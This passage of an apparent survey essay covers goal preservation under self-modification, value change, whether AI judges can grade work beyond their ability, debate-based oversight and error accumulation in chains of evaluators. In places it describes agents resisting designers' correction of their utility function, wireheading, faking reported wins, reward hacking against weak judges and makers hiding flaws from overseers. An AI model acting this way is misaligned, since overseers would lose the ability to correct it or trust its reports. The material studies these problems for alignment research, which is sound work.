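Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action includes both a move in the world and a choice of the utility function, or of the policy (the rule for choosing actions), that the agent will use next.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose it expects to win eight of its next ten games if it leaves itself alone, with a reward of 1 for each win. If it makes the change, it will no longer have any reason to play well, and will win none. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

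- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the utility function it will have by then. The change is worth 10 and leaving itself alone is worth 8, so it makes the change.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing the moves. Both options seem to be worth 8. It doesn't care which it takes, and may ruin itself by accident.
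- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees that its altered self would play badly. The change is worth 0 and leaving itself alone is worth 8, so it leaves itself alone.

A realistic agent with utility function *u* scores an action as E[*u*(*h*) + *γ* × *V*(*π*′, *h*)], where *h* is the history up to and including the world's response, *π*′ is the policy the agent will follow next, and *V* is the value of following *π*′ after *h*, as measured by *u*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An ignorant agent replaces *π*′ with its present policy, and a hedonistic agent replaces *u* with its next utility function.

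The theorem states that if an agent starts with a policy that is best by the realistic score, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers installing a policy that would act worse than its present one after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring, installing this policy would lower its expected score compared with keeping the present one. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

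An agent can still make harmless rewrites, such as one that makes its code faster. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains, and never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action would change it, and that the world's responses don't depend on those changes. The second assumption excludes the vengeful trader, whose rival reacts to what she values. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the game to report wins that never happened, since the program's utility function refers only to the reported reward. If the designers chose the original utility function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

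### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

A realistic agent judges its whole future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. On their view, an agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. An agent that drops a goal and later fails to achieve it is therefore not irrational in this way, because it no longer has the goal when it stops taking the means to it.

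In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She decides not to press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. The critic argues that her decision on the first day was irrational, because she still wanted the wall blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she kept the goal. A defender of the paper says of a similar case that the person fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal", because by then it is no longer hers.

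The critic seems right if Marian wants a blue wall, because the wall's colour doesn't depend on whether she still cares about it. The paper's argument fits better if she only wants to achieve whatever goals she has at each moment. But as another participant points out, an agent that maximised this kind of achievement would immediately give itself very easy goals. Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, not that agents will do this.

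The debate shows that goal preservation depends on how an agent's goals work. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that although an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, this doesn't explain why an agent would have a fixed goal. One reply is that unstable goals tend to become stable, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. People seem to have some values they would defend against almost anything and others they revise quite easily.

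### Which part stays fixed

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three things an agent might change: the local rules that produce its behaviour, the control rules that direct or revise them, and the criterion by which it judges revisions. Applied to values, this means an agent could change its everyday goals, or even its method of revising them, and still keep the criterion by which it judges the results.

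One of Koch's examples is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is correct, and the experimenter says only "right" or "wrong". Once she is reliably sorting by colour, the experimenter changes the correct rule to shape without telling her. She has to give up one aim and adopt another, and she may also learn to abandon a failing rule sooner. She judges both changes by the experimenter's answers, which she still accepts.

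Koch argues that an agent must hold some criterion fixed whenever it reaches a definite judgement about a change, but that it need not be the same criterion every time. This leads to a difficulty he calls the "evaluative lock". If the agent uses the old criterion to approve its replacement, the replacement has only the old criterion's authority. If the agent uses a different criterion, one can ask what justifies that criterion.

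Suppose a club needs a two-thirds vote to change any rule, including that one. Sixty per cent of the members want to double the fees, which is not enough. But 70% think that simple majorities are fairer, so they vote to lower the threshold to a simple majority, and then the 60% double the fees. The old rule allowed a change that led to the result it had been blocking. If the other 40% had foreseen this, they could have voted against lowering the threshold, as a realistic agent in their position would have done.

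Koch finds no uncontroversial case of an AI system revising its own ultimate criterion. He also doubts that psychotherapy or changes in people's preferences show people deliberately revising theirs. Some apparent changes of values may therefore leave a deeper standard unchanged.

### A gardener that listens

Suppose a program looks after a garden and assigns a 60% probability to the owner wanting vegetables and a 40% probability to her wanting flowers. She will say which tomorrow. A season of the right plants is worth 1 and a season of the wrong plants is worth 0.

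One way to build the program is to give it the goal of growing vegetables, plus a rule that changes the goal to flowers if the owner asks for them. A realistic agent will disable the rule, because ignoring the owner is worth 1 by its present goal, while listening to her is worth only 0.6. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

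A better goal for the agent is to grow whatever the owner wants. Planting vegetables without listening is then worth 0.6 and listening is worth 1, so the agent would give up as much as 0.4 of a season's value to hear her answer. If she asks for flowers, it pulls up the vegetable seedlings. Its utility function stays the same when it does this, though someone watching might say that its goal had changed.

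Someone whose stable value is "act on what I would endorse after learning more" can change her goals in much the same way. She may enjoy eating meat, learn how farms treat animals, and become a vegetarian. This change is a success by her stable value. The goal-preservation argument gives her a reason to protect her ability to learn and to refuse a pill that would make her dogmatic.

A small change in wording would make this fail. If she only wants to end up endorsing what she does, she can take a drug that makes her approve of everything, much as the hedonistic chess program would. If the gardener's goal were to give the owner whatever she ends up wanting, it could persuade her to want gravel, which needs no care. The stable value therefore has to distinguish learning from tampering, at least roughly. Ideal-adviser theories face the same problem in specifying how the adviser should be idealised.

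### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

Some learners seem to lack even a general value that would recommend the change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) discusses people who work to acquire a value they don't yet have. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who decides to learn to appreciate classical music despite having had little interest in it.

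Callard doesn't think people acquire values by approving or disapproving of parts of themselves. Suppose a woman decides that her concern for her appearance fits badly with her commitment to equality. She now believes she ought to care less about her appearance, but she may go on caring about it as much as before.

She might then try to train herself, like someone who values health and joins a gym hoping to learn to enjoy exercise. Callard adapts a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson to argue that this can't produce a really new value either. If the value follows from those the woman already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and if it doesn't, acquiring it isn't her own doing.

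Callard's solution is to let the listener the music student is trying to become, rather than the student as she is now, set the standard for her present efforts. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that part of each reason appeals to her now, but she will see the rest clearly only when she has changed. The student's present desires can still cause her actions in the ordinary way, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. The later self provides only the standard for judging how well those desires are aimed.

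A realistic agent could join the gym, because exercise serves its present goal of being healthy, but it is less clear whether it would attend the concerts. If the student already wants to enjoy whatever is worth enjoying, she is like the gardener and goes to find out what that includes. But Callard would say that her new self was then already contained in the old one. If she has no such value, it seems she should stay at home to preserve her goals, since concerts use up her evenings and may give her a taste that competes with what she cares about now.

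However, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes a utility function that gives every possible history a definite score. A student who can't yet say how good a life with music would be may not have one, and then the theorem doesn't apply to her. Omohundro would object that agents without a coherent utility function are open to exploitation. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. But the student only has a gap in her preferences, and can leave two lives unranked without switching back and forth between them.

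*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of *Aspiration*, also raises a more basic objection, that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no actual desire to engage in them. This seems a fair point about music. Many people who come to love Bach enjoyed some of his music early on, and that enjoyment was a value they already had that could lead them to more of it.

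A later self also seems to gain authority too easily. A man who joins a cult may act for a value he only partly grasps, admire the people who have it, and be grateful years later that he persisted. If he differs from the music student, the reason must be something other than their later selves' approval.

### Choosing without being able to imagine the result

The music student can change course after any lesson. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration* contrasts this with accounts in which a person decides once to be changed and the transformation then happens by itself. The best-known discussion of such decisions is L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014).

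Paul studies experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a first child is one of her main examples. A woman can't know in advance what loving her own child will be like, and that love is likely to change her preferences. Paul concludes that the woman can't work out how good parenthood would be for her by imagining it.

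Suppose she could predict how she would rate parenthood after having a child. She now rates life without children at 7 out of 10 and life as a parent at 3, but if she has a child she will rate it at 9. A realistic agent would use her current rating of 3 and remain childless. An agent that used her future rating of 9 would have the child, but by the same rule it would take a drug that made it rate a lifetime of counting pebbles at 10.

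The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed combining the ratings of a person's different selves, with a weight for each. If the woman would still give childlessness a 7 after years without children, parenthood comes out ahead only when her future rating gets more than two-thirds of the weight. But someone has to choose the weights, presumably her present self.

Paul's challenge is more basic, because the woman doesn't know that the numbers are 3 and 9. Other parents can tell her how satisfied they are, and surveys can show how people like her usually fare. This evidence is useful, but the parents are judging their satisfaction by standards that she may not share yet.

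Paul suggests that a person can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. This is consistent with goal preservation, because her curiosity is one of her present values and may outweigh her wish to keep some of the others. But a change chosen this way may not improve her, since she would also discover something from a change that made her worse.

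### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for improving one's values is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of inductive reasoning, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements that she makes calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing.

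For example, she may believe that people must always keep their promises, but also that she should miss a lunch appointment to help an injured stranger, so she will probably weaken the principle. If she disapproves of a neighbour's customs and can't find any acceptable principle behind her disapproval, she may give up the judgement. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements fit together and she sees no reason to change either. In the "wide" version of the method, she must also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

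On this view, an agent's present values guide changes to those same values. She can criticise any one of them in light of the rest, and over a lifetime she might replace most of them. No single value has to stay fixed, but she keeps relying on her sense of which beliefs are more convincing.

Richard Brandt objected that coherence can't make beliefs credible if they had no credibility to begin with, because fiction can be coherent too. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are sometimes required to kill at random. That person could follow the method correctly and end up with principles that fit this belief.

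Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave an example from ordinary reasoning. Many people think a fair coin is more likely to land tails after several heads in a row, and on reflection some would accept a principle to that effect. Their judgements and principles agree, but both are wrong, as a long enough record of coin tosses will show.

Defenders reply that the gambler hasn't reached a wide equilibrium if he has never studied probability. This is a good answer when the missing argument would persuade him. But the random killer may hear every argument against killing and remain unmoved. T. M. Scanlon has argued that critics have no real alternative to the method, and they seem to rely on their own considered judgements when they reject the killer's conclusion. This is a better defence of using the method than of trusting its results, though.

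### Stopping at the wrong values

Stuart Armstrong raises a related objection in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an essay on AI systems that refine values or build successors. Reflection stops when an agent, judging by its current values, sees no reason to change them. This stopping condition involves no comparison with the values the process began with, so a process that goes wrong will still end at values that their holder doesn't want to change.

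Armstrong adds that errors make the process more likely to stop too soon. For example, respect for human cultures is hard to reconcile with respect for individual freedom, but dropping one of them removes the conflict. The remaining values are then unlikely to restore the one that was dropped.

Suppose each revision has a 2% chance of deleting a certain value by mistake. If deleted values never return, the value has less than a 2% chance of surviving 200 revisions. If every revision after a deletion instead had a 10% chance of restoring it, the agent would have the value about 83% of the time in the long run. This suggests keeping a record of discarded values and the arguments for them, and reviewing it regularly. Libraries and dissenters help societies preserve and reconsider discarded values.

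Armstrong's remedies are to reduce errors, to specify most of the right values in advance, to stay close to the starting point, or to learn what bad endpoints have in common and avoid them. Staying close to the starting point preserves its faults as well as its virtues. For example, a slave owner in 1800 who let his values change only slightly would probably have kept his slaves.

One commenter on the essay suggests forbidding any revision that makes an agent's morality simpler, so that the agent can't just drop a value. Another replies that someone with different moral rules for different races would simplify his morality by adopting one set of rules for everyone. Most people would call this an improvement, so simplicity can't be what makes an endpoint bad.

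Others question whether there should be an endpoint at all. Human societies' values have never settled, and perhaps people should consider what kind of change they want rather than what final state. For example, they might want the world to change no faster than their values do, so that each generation more or less gets what it wants. This removes the worry about stopping too soon. But people could drift slowly and contentedly towards something terrible, so they would still need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones.

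### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute depends on whether the agent's present values include a standard for improving them. A paperclip maximiser has no such standard. It might study ethics to predict what people will do, but it would not treat anything it learned as a reason to want something other than paperclips. If a person wants her values to survive informed criticism, stability protects that wish and allows her other goals to change. One could test whether an agent has such a standard by giving it information that counts against one of its goals and observing whether it revises the goal, ignores the information or interferes with the source.

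The dispute also depends on whether some standard holds independently of any agent. The gambler's beliefs are wrong whatever he thinks of them. If moral beliefs can be wrong in the same way, a perfectly stable agent may be mistaken, even if nobody can show it. If they can't, calling a stable endpoint bad must mean it is bad by somebody's values, perhaps those of the people who began the process. Those people could still have good reason to prevent it.

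Even if an independent standard existed, the paperclip maximiser might know what the standard required and not care. An agent that does care still has to tell a better criterion from one that only looks better, which may be harder than acting on either.

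## Whether judging is easier than doing

Much of the hope for judges better than oneself depends on the idea that recognising good work takes less ability than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike states this principle as evaluation being easier than generation. He says people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

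Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. The code behind a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that the site works properly is quick. The second example is weaker than it looks, because a visitor can see that her photos load but not whether a stranger could read her private messages.

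### Programs that halt and programs that obviously halt

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that judging is not easier than doing in general. He thinks the intuition that it is easier comes from factoring and other problems in NP. Answers to these problems are easy to check by definition, so these examples are weak evidence that checking is easy for other problems.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. A beginner can do this in one line, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible submission, whether it halts. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who receives only the product has no feasible way to confirm that it has exactly two.

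Both tasks have many acceptable answers, which seems to make judging hard. If a question has only one right answer, a judge who can find it can check anyone else's answer by comparing the two. So for her, judging can't be much harder than doing. But writing a program that halts doesn't help her determine whether a different program, written by someone else, halts.

The best reply is that the judge doesn't have to accept every good answer. If she can't tell whether a program halts, she can send it back and ask for a proof or for a program that obviously halts. Whoever multiplied the two primes can give them to her. She can be a sound but incomplete evaluator, losing only some good work that she couldn't follow. People often delegate this way, as when an editor returns an article because its argument is unclear.

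This answers the halting example, but only if the maker can supply evidence that the judge can follow. A hacker can show that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack, and there may be no short way to do that. The same goes for showing that a long document contains no hidden message.

Defenders of the principle answer that writing secure software is also very hard, and that the judge can have other people or programs look for holes, then confirm each reported hole herself. This helps a lot, but software in which nobody has found a hole may still have one, which matters most when the maker was trying to hide something.

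Wentworth also doubts that experience can settle the question, because people who were regularly fooled would mostly not notice. His critic replied that we can look at cases where the truth comes out later. If Alice claims to have found a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still show she was right by attacking the system. Researchers can create similar cases by giving judges questions that are too hard for them but whose answers the researchers know.

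### Grading questions one cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested language models as judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. Because each judge had already answered the questions itself, the researchers could separate the ones it had got right from the ones it had got wrong.

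In one version of the test, the judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one. Krumdick and colleagues measured its agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two graders who each pass half of all answers would agree half the time by chance, so if they agree 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5.

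| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference answer | Questions it got wrong, no reference answer | Questions it got wrong, expert's answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Four of the five judges did somewhat better than chance at grading answers to questions they had got wrong, so they could sometimes recognise a correct answer they had failed to produce. But they were much less reliable on these questions than on those they had got right. Every judge improved greatly when it could compare the answers with an expert's (last column), which suggests that answers to the harder questions were not especially difficult to grade.

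GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it wrote its own reference answer before judging, presumably because it was comparing good answers with its own bad one. When the judges graded answers one at a time, on questions GPT-4o had got right, their kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.21 with a reference into which people had inserted errors, and 0.69 with an expert's reference.

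References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed gave 0.61, nearly as good as the experts' own. This result is more favorable to the principle, because checking a reference takes less work than writing one. However, the checker has to notice mistakes. The 40 extra questions came from a widely used benchmark with reference answers by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed these answers and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

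All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could answer many more of the questions. We can't tell from the experiment whether newer models show the same gap on the harder questions they can't answer.

### How much expert work a weak judge can save

A judge that often makes mistakes could still be useful if we knew how often it made them. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a new model's answers are right. Expert grades are accurate but expensive, while grades from another model are cheap but biased. She can have the other model grade every answer, ask an expert to regrade a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the model's average. If the judge passes 78% of all answers, but its pass rate in the sample is 12 percentage points below the expert's, she estimates that 90% of the answers are right.

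In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many expert grades a judge's verdicts can replace when evaluating a new model. If the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is right, then even unlimited verdicts from the judge can't help more than doubling the number of expert grades would.

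To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge will reject 85 wrong answers but also 135 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Adding the judge's verdicts can make expert grades more useful by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. Here *ρ*² is about 0.26, so 1,000 expert grades with the judge are at best about as useful as 1,350 without it. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, *ρ*² can't exceed one-half, which gives the limit of two.

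If the researcher skips the correction, the judge may rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to mark a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, and only 80 of its answers are right. One model gets those 80 questions and 5 others right, and a second model gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge marks each model wrong only on the extra questions, where the model is right and the judge is wrong. It therefore gives the first model 95 and the second 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

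Dorner and colleagues also tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. When the judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often well below two.

The theorem assumes that judging and doing are about equally hard, so it can't show whether they are. But its limit depends on that assumption, rising from 2 to 20 if the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model it grades.

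A researcher with no expert grades can still learn something by comparing several judges, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does with a statistical model. In a simple version, three judges answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the last two 62%. No other accuracies above 50% produce these three figures, so the researcher can calculate the accuracies from the agreement rates.

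The method fails if the judges share a misconception, because the extra agreement makes them seem more accurate than they are. The paper therefore recommends using true labels when the judges' independence is doubtful and researchers can get such labels. Language models trained on much the same text seem likely to share some misconceptions.

### Judges who hear an argument

The theorems on debate suggest that a weak judge should do better when two debaters argue in front of it. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

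Consultancy is easy to outperform. A judge who always trusted the adviser would be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in one of these studies, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in consultancies with human judges to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

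More recent experiments have also measured judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Language models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

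Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy.

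Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, the figure went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence for debate, but judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after a debate. They also started below 50%, so they would have risen to 50% if they had forgotten their earlier opinions and guessed.

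Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers present this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Combining judges helped people more. With a weighted vote, groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

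Model judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so these results are little evidence of how debate affects a judge facing questions beyond its ability. They may show a different problem, which is that debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct belief.

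### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also want to use weak judges to train stronger models by rewarding the answers the judge prefers. This makes the judge's task harder, because the model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks that work only on that judge.

However, the model doesn't have to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When they also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, it did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. This makes sense if the teacher's errors are haphazard, since the student can learn the pattern behind the correct labels, but a mistake the teacher makes every time becomes part of the pattern the student learns.

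Researchers have since used debate to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, and favours debate. Carro and colleagues describe two other results from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training produced less "reward hacking", meaning high scores without the intended performance, than a standard method that uses feedback from an AI system.

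### Proofs

Mathematics offers the best support for the view that judging is easier than doing. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a formal proof no matter how hard it was to find, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, though, and checking those takes judgement. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model learns to grade such proofs and another learns to write proofs that earn good grades. A grader can correctly give a bad proof a low mark but cite faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the listed faults were real. Using a great deal of computation for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a famously hard mathematics exam for undergraduates.

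DeepSeek also observed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find flaws. This suggests that a model can often recognise its own errors if judging is a separate task. DeepSeek built the writer and the grader from the same kind of model, so this isn't a case of a weak judge supervising a much stronger prover.

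On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, readers mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. That can take expertise when the definitions are subtle, but it is usually far less work than following the proof. If it doesn't, a mathematician has to read the whole argument, and few people may be qualified to do that for any given manuscript. Mathematicians have had hardly any time for either kind of checking, so nobody yet knows how many of the unformalised results are right.

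If the errors are rare and easy to find, that would be good evidence that experts can judge work they couldn't have produced. If specialists accept a proof and a later attempt to formalize it in Lean exposes a gap, they will at least learn of their mistake.

### Partial checks and disputed standards

Most fields have nothing like Lean. A programmer can run tests and an accountant can add up the columns, but these checks catch only some mistakes. Judging is easier for the parts the checks cover, and a maker who knows which parts those are can neglect the rest. A novice may not know which questions to ask. Someone buying software for the first time might test whether it works but not consider whether anyone else will be able to modify it later.

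Experts may disagree too. In the *No Free Labels* experiment, three experts graded each answer with the reference solution available, and they were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. That was sensible for testing the judges, but the paper's figures therefore describe the clearer cases.

Law is harder still. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. Another model graded their answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. The paper takes this as a failure of the model grader, which may well be right, but the difference alone doesn't show which grader is wrong. We would also need to know how closely two human committees would agree.

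When people disagree about what makes something good, as they do with poems, it's not clear what it would mean for a judge to recognise quality that she couldn't produce. A researcher can measure whether the judge agrees with critics, and Hume would say this agreement matters if the critics are practised and free of prejudice. But someone who rejects those critics won't count agreement with them as accuracy. An experiment can show that judging is easier than doing only if both sides accept some way of telling when the judge is wrong.

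### A harder test

None of these experiments combines all the conditions in dispute. A better test would use judges who clearly can't do the task and questions whose answers become known later. Researchers would train the makers for a long time to win the judges' approval, then increase the makers' capability while keeping the judges the same.

The evidence so far is mixed. A 2025 study described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Wentworth's worry would matter much less in practice if a later experiment found a method that stayed accurate as the gap grew, even against makers trained to deceive. It would matter more if accuracy fell while the judges stayed just as confident, because they could not tell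 when to send the work back.

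## Whether errors shrink or grow when each evaluator builds the next

A judge that cannot answer a hard question might still build a slightly better judge, which could build a better one in turn. Small gains at each step could make the last judge far better than any the first could have built directly. But if each step also adds a small error, the last judge may apply a different criterion from the one the first intended.

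John von Neumann saw both possibilities in the 1940s while studying machines that build other machines. In a passage quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he argued that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He never defined complexity precisely, so we can't use his threshold to tell which side a given chain of evaluators is on.

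### Three accepted updates that halve the score

Moser and colleagues show that a chain of updates can make a program worse even when the judge makes no mistakes by its own measure. Suppose a program has six tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right. The judge can compute only a proxy score, the number it gets right within a time limit. The original program gets all six right, but none within the limit. Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another, so the proxy score rises while the true score falls.

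| Program | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The judge accepts every update because the proxy score goes up each time. It can't detect the broken tasks, since a late answer already counted as a failure. Nobody is trying to fool the judge, and unlike the contrarian candidate, none of the programs refers to it. A time limit therefore defeats that candidate but doesn't prevent this kind of decline.

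If the limit were long enough for the late answers to arrive, the four programs would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the judge would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. The agent can then return to the original program if it has kept a copy. However, another chain could decline in the same way if its late answers arrive after the longer limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss can grow when the source of the proposals adapts to the testing schedule.

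### Four ways to be slightly wrong

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent which always chooses perfectly by its present goal can modify itself without getting worse at that goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They compared four imperfections:

- The agent sometimes takes an action worth up to *ε* less than the best one.
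- Its utility function is wrong by up to *ε* at each step.
- Its probabilities for what will happen next are wrong by up to *ε*.
- It discounts the future too steeply.

The agent gains between 0 and 1 at each step. If its discount factor *γ* is 0.9, the discounted total it can expect from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

For the last three imperfections, the possible loss does not grow with time. When *ε* is 0.01, an agent with a wrong utility function loses at most 0.2, and one with wrong probabilities loses at most about 1.65. These agents still choose perfectly given what they believe and want, so they never accept a modification that looks worse to them.

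With imperfect choice, by contrast, the loss after *t* steps can be as large as *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), up to the maximum of 10. It starts at 0.01 and can reach about 0.1 after 22 further steps, 1 after 44, and 10 after 66. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 10 that lies 66 steps ahead counts as slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent that makes mistakes of up to 0.01 might rewrite itself to do nothing useful from that point on.

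Anyone who discounts the future as the agent does would count this as a loss of only 0.01. But designers may have added the discount factor just to make planning manageable, and may care about the distant future much more than the agent does. Raising *γ* to 0.99 delays total failure past 900 steps but doesn't rule it out.

Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and that many imperfect agents might do much better. They also assume that nobody outside the agent can correct it.

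### An agent that wants correction

Paul Christiano made the opposing case in his 2017 essay "Corrigibility". He calls an agent corrigible if it wants, among other things, to help its overseer find and fix its mistakes. Even if such an agent has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it can tell that she would prefer its successor to have a better idea, so it tries to build one that does. Christiano concludes that a broad region of starting points leads to acceptable outcomes, much as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls towards the bottom. Designers would then have to start the agent within that region, but would not have to get its values exactly right.

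This is compatible with the results on stable goals. For example, the gardening program gives up vegetables when its owner asks for flowers. The agents that Tětek and colleagues describe, which have a wrong utility function, would keep their mistake.

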